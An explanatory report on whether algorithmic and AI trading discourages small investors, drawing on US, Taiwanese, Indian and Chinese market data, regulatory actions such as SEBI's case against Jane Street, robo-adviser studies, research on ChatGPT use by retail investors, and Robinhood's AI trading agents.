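The median investor in these groups put in $3,500 over the later five years, up from $1,980 in the earlier five. The later total is about $58 a month, and at an old commission of $8 an order, 14% of each monthly purchase would have gone to the broker.

About a third of 25-year-olds now have investment accounts, six times the proportion in 2015, according to JPMorganChase.

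The rise from 6% to 17% overstates how many people became regular investors. One transfer in five years is enough to count as an investor, and the JPMorganChase Institute found that lower-income investors are less likely to keep adding money over time. The figures also leave out workplace pensions, because those contributions come out of pay before it reaches the bank. A worker who already owned shares through a pension and then opened a trading account would count as a new investor in the bank's data but not in the Federal Reserve's survey. This helps explain why ownership rose much less in the survey, from 53% of families in 2019 to 56% in 2025.

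Whether these savers stay seems to depend on how much cash they have. They were more likely to invest when they had at least $1,500 to $2,000 in accessible savings, about two weeks' worth, and they paid in most around the times of year-end bonuses and tax refunds. Trading programs were already widespread in the years the sample covers, so for people on $29,000 a year, a spare $2,000 probably mattered more than who was on the other side of the trade.

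Withdrawals have also increased. The JPMorganChase Institute's *More U.S. households are supporting spending by drawing on investment wealth* found that the share of people who take more out of their investment accounts than they put in has doubled since 2019. Wealthier people over 65 led the rise. The withdrawals grew from 3.5% of total spending in April 2019 to 6.8% in April 2026. After years of rising prices, this looks more like retired people spending their gains than people leaving the market.

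### The flash crash and the money that left funds

The best case for the opposite view comes from 2010. On the afternoon of 6 May, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. American regulators traced the start of the plunge to a program that sold $4.1 billion of futures regardless of price. Market makers withdrew, and a few well-known shares briefly traded at a cent. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the plunge, more than 20,000 in all, so someone whose automatic sell order went through at half the usual price had to accept the loss.

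In the months after the crash, savers kept withdrawing money from funds that invested in American shares, and many commentators blamed the crash and the fast traders behind it. An investor who sees prices collapse for no visible reason might well decide to avoid the market.

But savers had already withdrawn a net $234 billion from equity funds in 2008, two years before the flash crash. Most of the fall in share ownership after 2007 also came before the crash. The JPMorganChase Institute found that transfers to investment accounts stagnated from 2010 to 2015, and it links this stagnation to the recession. The effect of the flash crash is therefore impossible to isolate using these figures.

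Withdrawals from funds also don't show that people left the market. Between 2007 and 2014, American savers took about $660 billion out of actively managed domestic share funds, while index funds for the same shares received about $1 trillion, according to the Investment Company Institute. Much of the money leaving the active funds was moving to cheaper index funds.

### Entering the market and doing well in it

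In *Online Investors* (2002), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 1,607 people who switched from telephone to online trading in the 1990s. These investors beat the market by more than two percentage points a year before the switch and trailed it by more than three afterwards. They traded more often and more speculatively once they were online. Part of the fall must be the end of a lucky streak, since people tend to switch after a good run. But that alone should have brought them back to about average, and they ended up well below it. Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence, fed by recent success and by the feeling of control that online trading gives.

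*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), a study of about 66,000 American households, found that those who traded most earned 11.4% a year between 1991 and 1996, while the market returned 17.9%. Most of that gap came from trading costs, which have since fallen sharply. Frequent traders today would lose less on each order, but low costs also encourage people to trade more.

The most complete evidence on who gains from individuals' losses comes from Taiwan. Barber, Odean, Yi-Tsung Lee and Yu-Jane Liu obtained the records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1995 to 1999, when individuals did about 90% of the trading. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), they calculated that trading reduced individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's national income.

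| Source of individuals' losses | Share of the total | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on trades | 34% | 1.3 |
| Commissions | 32% | 1.2 |
| Buying shares that did worse than those they sold | 27% | 1.0 |
| Moving in and out of the market at bad times | 7% | 0.3 |

Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year after costs, and foreign institutions received nearly half of institutional profits. Almost all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept the available price in order to trade immediately. Trading against someone better informed is most dangerous with these orders.

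Two-thirds of the losses went to the government and brokers, not to more skilled traders. Individuals kept trading heavily throughout the five years. In a later study of Taiwanese day traders, the same researchers found that those who lost money were more likely to quit, as theories of exit predict, but many continued despite long records of losses. Individuals can therefore lose a lot of money in a market without many of them leaving, so the number who take part is a poor measure of how well the market serves them.

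Newcomers' money is also moving into riskier products. Options accounted for about $650 billion of American retail trading in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a set price until a set date, and it can easily become worthless. Nearly half of retail options volume at Citadel Securities is now in contracts that expire the same day, up from 13% in 2021 (Citadel Securities, 2026). These contracts can be expensive even without a commission. Svetlana Bryzgalova, Anna Pavlova and Taisiya Sikorskaya (2023) found that bid-ask spreads averaged 12.6% on the short-dated options that individuals prefer. Virtu puts the median spread on shares in the S&P 500 at about 0.06% in April 2026.

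### Why AI could turn out differently

The American record is evidence against the simplest fear, that individuals leave because machines trade better than they do. It is weaker evidence about AI trading, because access costs fell enormously as trading became electronic and cannot fall much further.

Suppose taking part in the market costs a household $100 a year, $60 in fees and $40 worth of its own time. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 and the same dislike of risk as before, the formula for the smallest wealth worth investing gives about $8,900. Free trading removes the $60 and lowers this threshold to about $3,600. If better-informed investors then push the Sharpe ratio down to 0.2, the threshold rises to $8,000, still slightly below where it started. If the ratio falls again, to 0.15, the threshold rises to about $14,200, and brokers cannot offset this by cutting fees because trading is already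 free.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that AI trading will lower the Sharpe ratio that much, but they illustrate how the same improvement in professionals' information could be harmless in one decade and harmful in the next. The outcome also depends on who gets the new information. EDGAR gave everyone with an internet connection the same documents, and some individuals became better investors. The satellite images of car parks were far too expensive for most individuals, who became worse at choosing retailers' shares.

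The recent figures are only partly reassuring. Hedge funds' use of generative AI spread rapidly between 2022 and 2024, and individuals' share of trading was close to a record in 2025. But the S&P 500 more than tripled between the end of 2015 and the end of 2025, and someone whose shares return 12% in a year when the market returns 15% may not want to leave. A long fall in prices would be a harder test. After the last one ended in 2009, share ownership did not return to its earlier level until 2019.

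## What happened to small investors in India and China?

The number of individual investors grew for years in India and China, where automated firms trade against so many individuals that any discouraging effect of losing to machines should be easy to see. About nine in ten Indians who traded share derivatives lost money each year, yet the number trading doubled in three years and fell only after the regulator changed the rules. In China, people opened tens of millions of accounts while complaining that computer-driven funds were profiting unfairly at their expense.

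### How index options became a mass market in India

An index option is a bet on where a share index will stand on a set day. Suppose India's Nifty 50 index is at 25,000, and an option pays its buyer the amount by which the index ends above 25,100. The option costs ₹40 per unit and the smallest order is 25 units, so the smallest bet costs ₹1,000, or about $12 at the mid-2025 exchange rate. If the index ends at 25,200, the buyer receives ₹2,500. If it ends at 25,100 or below, she receives nothing and the seller keeps her ₹1,000.

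The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, has studied these traders since 2023. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, by SEBI economists Patankar and Rath (2026), attributes the boom to a long rise in share prices, phone apps, cheaper trading and easier access. The exchanges also introduced options that expired weekly and cut the minimum order. By early 2024, at least one index option expired on almost every trading day. An option in its last hours costs little, and a small move in the index can multiply its value. Options on their final day made up 38% of index option trading in the year to March 2022 and 70% in the year to March 2025.

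The number of individuals trading Indian share derivatives (options and futures) rose from about 730,000 in the year to March 2015 to 10.6 million in the year to March 2025. Few of them were using derivatives to protect shares they owned. Of those who traded in the two years to March 2026, 35% owned no shares or share funds at the end of that period, and another 37% owned less than ₹50,000 worth. In the year to March 2026, 43% of traders were under 30 and 93% traded only options. About three-quarters of those whose income was known to SEBI, the market regulator, had declared less than ₹500,000 (about $5,900) a year.

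### What individuals lost, and to whom

SEBI's *Analysis of Profits & Losses in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY22-FY24)*, published in September 2024, found that 93% of individual traders lost money over the three years to March 2024. Their combined loss after costs was ₹1.81 trillion, or about $21 billion. In July 2025, SEBI's *Comparative study of growth in Equity Derivatives Segment vis-à-vis Cash Market* reported that 91% lost money in the year to March 2025, and that their combined loss was ₹1.06 trillion, 41% more than the year before. SEBI later raised that figure to ₹1.12 trillion after adding two more brokers to its sample.

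The table extends the record to March 2026. Its trader counts cover the whole market, but its loss figures come from brokers that serve about 90% of individual traders.

| Year to March | Individuals trading | Share who lost | Combined loss after costs | First-time traders | Traders who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.1 million | 90% | ₹0.41 trillion | 3.0 million | 0.4 million |
| 2023 | 6.7 million | 92% | ₹0.66 trillion | 3.0 million | 1.1 million |
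| 2024 | 9.6 million | 91% | ₹0.75 trillion | 4.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 2025 | 10.6 million | 91% | ₹1.12 trillion | 3.4 million | 2.6 million |
| 2026 | 8.8 million | 88% | ₹0.92 trillion | 2.1 million | 4.6 million |

Experience did not help traders avoid losses. Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose* reports from a second SEBI study that the share of traders who lost money rose from 91% among those in their first year to 96.5% among those with four years in the market. The rise may come from adding up results over more years rather than from traders getting worse. In the latest single year, newcomers and regulars lost equally often, at just under 88%. Only 0.5% of those who traded in all five years to March 2026 made money every year.

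Before costs, one trader's loss in derivatives is another's gain. SEBI's accounts of the whole market show that individuals lost ₹1.70 trillion before costs over the two years to March 2026, while every other group gained.

| Who gained, two years to March 2026 | Gain before costs | Share of individuals' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firms trading with their own money | ₹904 billion | 53% |
| Foreign investors | ₹450 billion | 26% |
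| Companies and trusts | ₹142 billion | 8% |
| Mutual funds | ₹82 billion | 5% |
| Partnerships | ₹77 billion | 5% |
| Others | ₹46 billion | 3% |

Brokers, exchanges and the government also took a share of individuals' losses. In India, fees and taxes made up about 27% of individuals' loss after costs in the latest year, compared with two-thirds in the Taiwanese study. Most of the Indian losses therefore went to other traders, including proprietary firms, which trade with their own money. Ten of India's 693 proprietary firms earned about three-quarters of the group's gains.

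### How much of this did algorithms win?

SEBI's best-known finding is that in the year to March 2024, 97% of foreign investors' profits and 96% of proprietary firms' profits came from "algo entities". The share had reached 99% by the 2026 study. Rediff (2024) reported the 97% and 96% figures as the share of profits from algorithmic trading, alongside complaints that overseas firms were profiting at the expense of household savings.

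SEBI's definition is looser than that, since it counts anyone who placed at least one algorithmic order during the year as an algo entity. If a bank makes most of its money from traders' own decisions but uses a program once to split up an order, all of its profits are included. The figures are best read as the share of profits earned by firms that use algorithms at all. Even so, 370 of the 693 proprietary firms placed no algorithmic orders in the latest year, and together they earned about 1% of the group's profits. SEBI's data don't identify machine learning, so they can't be used to measure AI trading in particular.

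About 15% of individuals count as algo entities, and they lost heavily too. Many are classified that way only because their broker's software closed their positions at the end of the day.

Options trading itself explains much of individuals' losses. The same automated firms trade both futures and options, but 66% of individual futures traders lost money in the latest year, compared with 88% of options traders. Individuals' results in futures rose and fell with the market, while their options lost money in almost every quarter, including one in which the Nifty gained about 9%. According to TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), which reprints the regulator's summary, nearly 97% of individuals mostly bought options. Those who mostly sold them were the only group whose typical member made money.

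Individuals seem to pay too much for options, as they do for lottery tickets, and would probably lose to any patient seller. European regulators found in 2018 that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets that customers usually make against their own broker. Algorithms may let a few firms sell to millions of people at once and manage the risk cheaply. That would help explain who collects the money more than why individuals lose it.

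### The case against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American firm Jane Street of manipulating Indian share indexes. Jane Street earned more from trading that year than any Wall Street bank. The main example in SEBI's interim order is 17 January 2024, when options on Bank Nifty, an index of large banks, were about to expire.

SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought ₹43.7 billion of the banks' shares and futures in the morning, which pushed up the index. This made options that pay when the index rises more expensive and options that pay when it falls cheaper. The firm sold the first kind and bought the second, building a bet on a fall that was about as sensitive to the index as a ₹321 billion short position. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. It lost about ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures and made about ₹7.3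 billion on the options. SEBI also alleges that on other days the firm traded heavily near the close to move the index level that determined the options' payouts.

SEBI impounded ₹48.4 billion (about $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains and barred Jane Street from the market. Jane Street told its staff that the trades were "basic index arbitrage". It said options implied a higher price for the index than the banks' shares did, so it bought the cheaper shares and sold the more expensive options, which brings the two prices together. SEBI's strongest reply is that the options position was over seven times the size of the share and futures purchases, whereas the two sides of a plain arbitrage roughly match. A firm may also legally bet that the index will fall, so the dispute is over whether Jane Street bought the shares to move the price.

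Jane Street paid the money into an escrow account, and SEBI let it return to the market later that month. In September 2025 the firm appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents it needed for its defence, including earlier reviews that had found no manipulation. SEBI's findings are allegations, because it issued the order before hearing the firm's side. India's finance ministry told Parliament that SEBI had acted against four entities over alleged manipulation between January 2023 and March 2025. The ministry didn't name them in that answer, but the order covers the same dates and four Jane Street companies.

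Even if SEBI proves all its allegations, manipulation would account for little of what individual investors lost. The sum SEBI impounded is less than 3% of their losses in the two years to March 2025. It is about an eighth of the ₹365 billion that SEBI says Jane Street made in India over the period.

### Limits on options and rules for individuals' algorithms

SEBI had already tightened its rules to curb the options boom. Between November 2024 and April 2025 it limited each exchange to weekly options on a single index, made buyers pay the full price upfront and demanded more collateral from sellers on expiry days. It also raised the minimum value of an index contract to between ₹1.5 million and ₹2 million. In the Nifty example, this increased the smallest order from 25 units to 75, and the smallest bet from ₹1,000 to ₹3,000. The government separately raised the tax on derivatives trades in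 October 2024.

In 2025 SEBI restricted very large traders by capping each trader's net position in index options at ₹15 billion at the end of the day and ₹50 billion during the day. The intraday cap is less than a sixth of the position that SEBI attributes to Jane Street on 17 January 2024.

SEBI also wrote rules for individuals who want to trade with algorithms. Under a circular of February 2025, which took full effect in April 2026, they must send their programs' orders through a broker, and every order carries a tag that lets the exchange trace it. Someone who writes her own program must register it with the exchange if it sends more than ten orders a second. A seller of ready-made programs needs the exchange's approval, and must also register as a research analyst if customers can't see a program's logic. The rules should make fraudulent trading robots harder to sell, but they don't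 reduce the gap in capital and skill between individual investors and large firms.

### Did people leave because of algorithms, losses or rules?

The number of individuals trading derivatives in India fell by 18% in the year to March 2026, the first yearly fall in a decade. Tiwari's *Sebi intervention in F&O marks 20% decline in individual investors* attributed an earlier drop to mounting losses and tighter rules. SEBI says its data can't establish the cause.

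People who stopped trading were barely more likely than others to have just lost money, so losses alone don't seem to explain why they stopped. Between 86% and 89% of them had lost money in the quarter before, while about 85% of all individuals' quarters ended in a loss. Big losers were unusually persistent. Of those who lost more than ₹1 million in the three years to March 2024, 88% traded again in the next two years, the same proportion as among people who won that much. Among those who won or lost less than ₹100,000, only 53% to 55% did. *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), by the dean of NISM, a training institute that SEBI founded, suggests that big losers stay because leaving would mean admitting the loss. They may also stay because people who bet a lot are keener on trading.

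The rules fit the pattern better. Between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, the number of people trading index options fell by 26.8%. The number trading options on single companies, which the limits on weekly expiries and index contract sizes didn't cover, fell by only 9.4%. If index traders would otherwise have left at the same rate as single-company traders, the index rules account for about two-thirds of the fall in index traders. This estimate is rough because the two groups differ and many people belong to both. The decline also began slightly before the rules took effect, and falling share prices and the higher tax probably contributed.

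In the year to March 2026, the number of people who traded less than ₹10,000 in total fell by 37%, while the number who traded more than ₹100 million rose by 3%. The increase in the minimum bet is a plausible reason for the smallest traders to stop, but it didn't shrink the market for long. By March 2026, daily spending on index options was nearly twice what it had been in November 2024.

Algorithms are the weakest explanation for when the number of individuals fell. Foreign and proprietary firms were already making nearly all their profits through algo entities in the year to March 2024, when a record 4.3 million individuals joined. The number of such firms then grew steadily, while the number of individuals rose for another year and then fell. It is hard to attribute that sudden fall to something that was changing slowly.

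### Individuals and quantitative funds in China

Individuals held 21% of the Shanghai stock market's value in 2017 but accounted for 82% of trading, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's yearbook. Companies and other corporate owners, including state bodies, held about three-fifths and rarely traded. Chinese households have tended to buy shares themselves, whereas Americans invest through workplace pensions. Individuals' share of trading fell below 70% in 2021, according to the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC).

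Quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose and trade shares, grew quickly in the meantime. In September 2023 Chinese regulators estimated that accounts using programme trading (the Chinese term for algorithmic trading) held about 5% of the market's value and did about 29% of the trading.

Many individuals felt that the rules favoured these funds. Someone who buys a Chinese share can't sell it until the next trading day. A fund that already owns 10,000 shares can buy another 10,000 in the morning and sell the old ones in the afternoon, in effect trading within the day. Individuals can do this too, but few own enough shares or can watch prices all day. It was also easier for funds than for individuals to borrow shares to sell.

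The resentment peaked in early 2024, when the market slumped and small companies' shares, which many quantitative funds held, fell especially hard. On 19 February, the first trading day after the Lunar New Year holiday, the fund manager Ningbo Lingjun sold ¥2.57 billion of shares in about the first minute, as the main indexes dipped. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges stopped it from trading for three days and began proceedings to censure it publicly. Lingjun apologised but said its funds had bought ¥187 million more than they sold over the whole day. A fund can move prices sharply at the open even if it ends the day as a net buyer.

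The CSRC published rules on programme trading in May 2024, and they took effect that October. Traders must report their accounts, money, strategies and software before they start. An account counts as high-frequency if it places and cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. The daily threshold is fairly easy to reach, because it averages about 1.4 orders a second over China's four-hour session. High-frequency traders must report more, and exchanges may charge them higher fees. Detailed exchange rules followed in July 2025 and require brokers and exchanges to watch for bursts of orders, rapid cancellations and large trades that quickly move prices.

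Other curbs went further. In July 2024 the CSRC suspended the main channel through which brokers borrowed shares to lend to short sellers, and required private funds to post more collateral for short selling. Since January 2026, investors who trade mainland shares through Hong Kong have had to report programme trading. That month, Bloomberg reported that futures exchanges were telling brokers to move fast-trading clients' servers out of the exchanges' data centres, which would remove much of those clients' speed advantage.

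The CSRC accepts that programme trading can make markets more liquid. It defends the curbs by arguing that such traders have clear advantages over small investors in technology, information and speed, and that similar strategies can amplify price swings when they all act at once. The funds reply that they supply liquidity by buying when others want to sell, and that driving them out would make trading more expensive for the individuals the rules are meant to protect. American evidence on algorithmic trading supports the funds in ordinary conditions, but less so in a slump like that of early 2024, when funds with similar holdings had to sell the same small companies' shares together.

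The CSRC counted about 1,600 high-frequency accounts in June 2024, over 20% fewer than at the start of the year. If these traders had been keeping individuals away, the decline should have brought people back, but the Shanghai exchange reported only about a million new share accounts that August. The number jumped to about 6.8 million in October, when the programme trading rules took effect. However, the government had announced a large package of support for the economy and the stock market in late September, and share prices had soared. Investors were much more likely to be responding to the price rise than to a reporting rule.

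### Losing money and staying in the market

Chinese individuals also kept investing after heavy losses. Li An, Dong Lou and Donghui Shi found in *Wealth Redistribution in Bubbles and Crashes* (2022) that the least wealthy 85% of investors in Shanghai lost about ¥250 billion to the richest 0.5% during the boom and crash of 2014 and 2015. Programme trading was much less common then, so small investors could lose that much without trading against fast machines. Investors opened about 25 million new accounts in 2024 and 27 million in 2025, though these are numbers of accounts, not people, and many accounts may be little used.

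The same thing happened in ordinary share trading in India. A SEBI study summarised by TaxGuru found that the number of individuals who bought and sold shares within a day more than quadrupled between the years to March 2019 and March 2023, although seven in ten lost money. Indians also kept opening share accounts after the options boom peaked, so people who gave up index options may still have owned shares. The number of accounts passed 200 million in August 2025, though many people hold more than one.

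As in Taiwan, India's derivatives market still had many traders after years of heavy losses, but the yearly totals don't show how many people joined and left. About 20 million Indians traded share derivatives at some point in the 11 years to March 2026, and fewer than nine million did so in the last of those years. ThePrint reports that of the 2.44 million people who lost money in both the year to March 2022 and the year to March 2023, 580,000 had stopped trading derivatives a year later. More than seven times as many newcomers started in the year to March 2024.

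The number of first-time derivatives traders in India then fell from 4.3 million in the year to March 2024 to 3.4 million the year after. SEBI's limits applied for only the last few months of that second year. Some people may have stayed away because friends had lost money, or because SEBI's widely reported study of September 2024 found that nine in ten traders did.

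## Do cheap AI tools put small investors on equal terms?

Individuals who lost money on Indian options were mostly trading against firms with much better technology. Cheap AI could reduce that disadvantage. For a few dollars a month, anyone can now ask a language model to read a company's accounts, write a trading program or place orders. Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks* suggests that such tools let users of Robinhood, the free-trading app, compete more closely with institutions. *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026), a column in Advisor Perspectives, goes further and argues that the barrier between hobbyists and institutional-grade trading systems has collapsed.

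The claim that AI narrows the gap between small investors and professionals may mean that it makes investing cheaper to start, that it helps people avoid mistakes such as putting all their savings into one company, or that it gives them an edge over professionals, so that they beat the market. A saver who moves from one company's shares to a broad fund benefits even though she has no edge over anyone. There is fairly good evidence that AI makes it cheaper to start and reduces mistakes, at least for some people, but poor evidence that it gives them an edge.

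### Automated advisers

An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, invests a customer's money by formula. The customer answers questions about her age, savings and attitude to risk. The software then picks a mix of funds, for example 70% shares and 30% bonds, and keeps it close to that target. If she puts in $1,000 and the shares rise by 20%, she has $840 in shares and $300 in bonds, so the software moves $42 from shares to bonds. Most of these services follow fixed rules and don't forecast prices, so they are not AI trading. But they have existed long enough to show what happens when software offers small savers a service that used to be for the rich.

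Automated advisers typically charge about 0.25% a year. That is $12.50 on a $5,000 account, far too little to pay for a human adviser's time. Still, many automated advisers used to turn small accounts away. Reher and Sokolinski (2024) studied what happened when Wealthfront, then the largest independent automated adviser in the United States, cut its minimum balance from $5,000 to $500 in 2015 (*Robo advisors and access to wealth management*).

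After Wealthfront cut its $5,000 minimum investment, the share of its participants who came from the second and third fifths of American households by wealth rose from about 15% to 31%. These households had between $1,000 and $42,000. The number of wealthier participants did not jump in the same way, so a general surge of interest in automated advice is an unlikely explanation. Most new middle-class customers invested exactly $5,000 before the cut and less afterwards, as one would expect if the minimum had been forcing them to put in more than they wanted.

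The poorest fifth did not join when the minimum investment fell from $5,000 to $500. The change cut the share of savings that someone with $6,000 had to commit from 83% to 8%, but someone with $800 would still have had to commit 63%.

Reher and Sokolinski used a model of lifetime saving to estimate that the new customers gained as much as they would from spending 0.8% more throughout their lives, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000 a year. Customers over 55 gained almost three times as much as those under 35, because many of the younger ones would soon have saved $5,000 anyway.

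This is strong evidence that lower minimums bring less wealthy people into professional-style management. It is weaker evidence that they bring more people into share ownership, because many of the new customers already owned shares. The evidence also comes from one company's customers, all of whom had sought out automated investing.

### Do automated advisers prevent mistakes?

Most of the benefit that Reher and Sokolinski calculated came from spreading risk. When they removed the better diversification from the model, the gain shrank by 70%. Greater exposure to the stock market added almost nothing, because customers had already increased it on their own.

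Diversification also affects whether investing is worthwhile. Suppose each company's shares have a volatility of 40% and return an average of 6 percentage points more than a safe account, and the correlation between any two companies' returns is 0.25. Holding one company gives a Sharpe ratio (extra return divided by volatility) of 0.15, and dividing the money among 50 companies raises it to 0.29. With a yearly cost of $100 and the same dislike of risk as in the earlier examples, this lowers the wealth at which investing becomes worthwhile from about $35,600 to about $9,400. Better diversification can therefore bring people into the market, as lower fees can.

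Automated advice seems to attract the investors who most need help diversifying. Reher and Sun (2019) found in *Automated Financial Management* that investors with poorly diversified portfolios were more likely to sign up. An increase of one standard deviation in under-diversification raised the probability of signing up by three percentage points.

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a different kind of tool in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019). An Indian broker gave its customers a program that recommended trades based on the shares they already held, which they could accept. Customers who had held shares in fewer than five companies ended up with more diversified, less volatile portfolios and earned better returns. Those who had held shares in more than ten traded more after adopting the tool and did no better. Both groups became less prone to some common errors, such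 as selling winners too early and holding on to losers, though the tool did not eliminate them.

The customers who adopted the Indian tool had more money than the others and had already been earning better risk-adjusted returns, but they were not the ones with the most to gain from it. If a broker simply offers such a tool to everyone, the beginners who would benefit most may be the last to try it.

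### Chatbots as analysts

While an automated adviser allocates a person's savings, a chatbot can help her judge a particular company, which is much closer to what professional analysts do. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information.

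Earnings calls are a good place to look for the effects of cheap AI tools. American companies must make these calls available to everyone at the same time, but a transcript averages about 7,000 words, and few individuals read one before trading. Large investors had already used software to read them for years. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study by Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou of whether ChatGPT changed this.

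One study used ChatGPT to score 19 years of earnings calls by sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the news sounded. It compared the scores with trades by retail investors and by short sellers, who are mostly sophisticated institutions. Short sellers had traded in line with the scores since well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Retail investors began to do so almost immediately after the release, but the link between their trades and the scores nearly vanished during ChatGPT outages.

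The outages are the strongest part of this evidence, because few of the other things that changed in markets after 2022 would have stopped for an afternoon when OpenAI's servers failed. The test is not perfect, since outages can coincide with heavy use on busy news days, but it makes coincidence a much less likely explanation.

Small investors can trade in the same direction as professionals and still earn less, because professionals trade first. Suppose a share closes at $20, good news comes out on an earnings call that evening, and trading programs push the price to $20.80 within seconds. Over the next month it drifts up to $21. The fastest buyers earn close to a dollar a share, while an individual who asks ChatGPT about the call and buys the next morning earns 20 cents. She still does better than if she had misread the news and sold at $20.80, a mistake ChatGPT helped her avoid.

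Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied how ChatGPT outages affected the whole market in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* Trading volume fell during outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Bid-ask spreads also narrowed, and individual trades moved prices less. This suggests that market makers faced fewer well-informed customers during outages, and that some ChatGPT users were profiting at other people's expense when it was working. These users may have included professionals, since Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds gained from the same tools. An individual who doesn't use AI could be paying slightly wider spreads because others do.

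### Who gains more from an AI summary

A tool that helps everyone can still widen the gap between users if skilled users benefit more. Alex Kim, David Kim, Maximilian Muhn, Valeri Nikolaev and Eric So tested this in *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality* (2024). Participants received either raw transcripts or AI summaries of earnings calls that 200 companies held between 2010 and 2022, and forecast each company's earnings for the next year.

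LeCompte reports in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* that summaries matched to the reader's level of knowledge improved forecast accuracy by 18% among sophisticated participants and 7% among unsophisticated ones, compared with the raw transcripts. If these percentages are reductions in average error, and the two groups began with errors of $0.80 and $1.00 a share, their errors would fall to about $0.66 and $0.93. Both groups would forecast better, but the gap between them would grow from 20 cents to 27.

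That could harm the less skilled investor, depending on who she trades with. If she used to trade mostly with institutions that already had AI, her 7% improvement helps her catch up with them. If she trades with other individuals, she has fallen further behind. Putting company filings online also helped the better-equipped individuals most.

Better forecasts also depend on people asking the chatbot a fair question. *The Double-Edged Mind*, an online experiment with 374 people who could earn money from their choices, compared participants who had a chatbot, a search engine or no extra information. Chatbot users were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it. They appeared to find investing easier and feel more confident in their decisions.

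This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can increase participation, but the market was experimental and the sample was small. With three equal groups and about half of people investing, a gap between two groups would need to be around 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could detect only a large effect and may overstate its size.

The same experiment also tested whether a chatbot makes people's errors worse. The researchers led participants to hold certain beliefs and observed what they asked it. Participants used the chatbot to confirm those beliefs and came away holding them more strongly, even though the chatbot itself was unbiased. If a beginner who suspects that a share will double asks for the five best reasons to buy it, the chatbot will list them.

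The models also make mistakes that do not come from the user. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* tested eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on an investment task in which they could estimate the chance of a good outcome and then recommend a choice. The estimates were close to correct, but irrelevant cues, including pictures, changed the recommendations, so a model could still recommend the wrong bet. An investor who checked only its reasoning about the odds would miss the error.

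### Agents that place the orders

In May 2026 Robinhood went beyond advice and let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. The agents could trade shares at first and soon options too. On 29 September the company announced agents inside the app itself, for people who don't know how to connect one. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described a demonstration in which a user named an agent, chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gave it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford shares. Other brokers, including eToro and Public, also let customers connect outside agents.

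The agent can spend only the money the customer moves into a separate account. The customer approves each trade unless she turns that setting off, according to Robinhood (2026). The company also planned "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, such as checking the market every morning and buying if certain conditions hold.

| Date in 2026 | What Robinhood reported about agent accounts |
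|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 accounts |
| Late September | More than 150,000 customers with accounts, and almost 30 million uses of its tools a day |
| Late October | More than $250 million in the accounts |

The July figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, and the October figure from the company's earnings call, as reported in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Adoption has been fast, but agents are still a tiny part of the business. About one customer in 200 had an agent account in September, and the accounts held less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform in October. That works out to an average of about $1,700 per account, or less if more customers had opened one by then.

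Thirty million uses a day is about 200 for each customer with an agent account. Roberts calls these transactions, but Robinhood counted uses of its tools, which also supply market data. The Information reported in July that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Others compared an agent's results with their own or had several agents compete.

Robinhood also has an ordinary automated investing service, which chooses and manages a portfolio for a small percentage fee. By late April it had attracted more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion, over six times as much money as the agent accounts held six months later. The automated service spreads a customer's money by default, while an agent follows whatever strategy she gives it, so the agent is not a more advanced version of the same service, as she might assume.

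Legal protection differs too. American automated advisers normally register as investment advisers and must act in their clients' interest. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that an agent's suggestions are like those a customer might get from a friend or the internet. Nobody yet knows who would be liable if an agent misread an instruction and lost the money in the account. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were questioning the SEC about investor protection.

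### Will the agents beat the market?

Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, says the company is delivering "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". The Bloomberg opinion column *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most individuals who pick shares lose money or do worse than the market.

That record doesn't settle the matter, because individuals might do badly for reasons an agent could remove, such as panic or impatience. A bigger obstacle is that, as with active funds, a tool available to millions of people, including professionals, can't raise active investors' average return above the market's. It might reduce individuals' losses to professionals, which would be worthwhile, but less than people would expect from "hedge fund tools".

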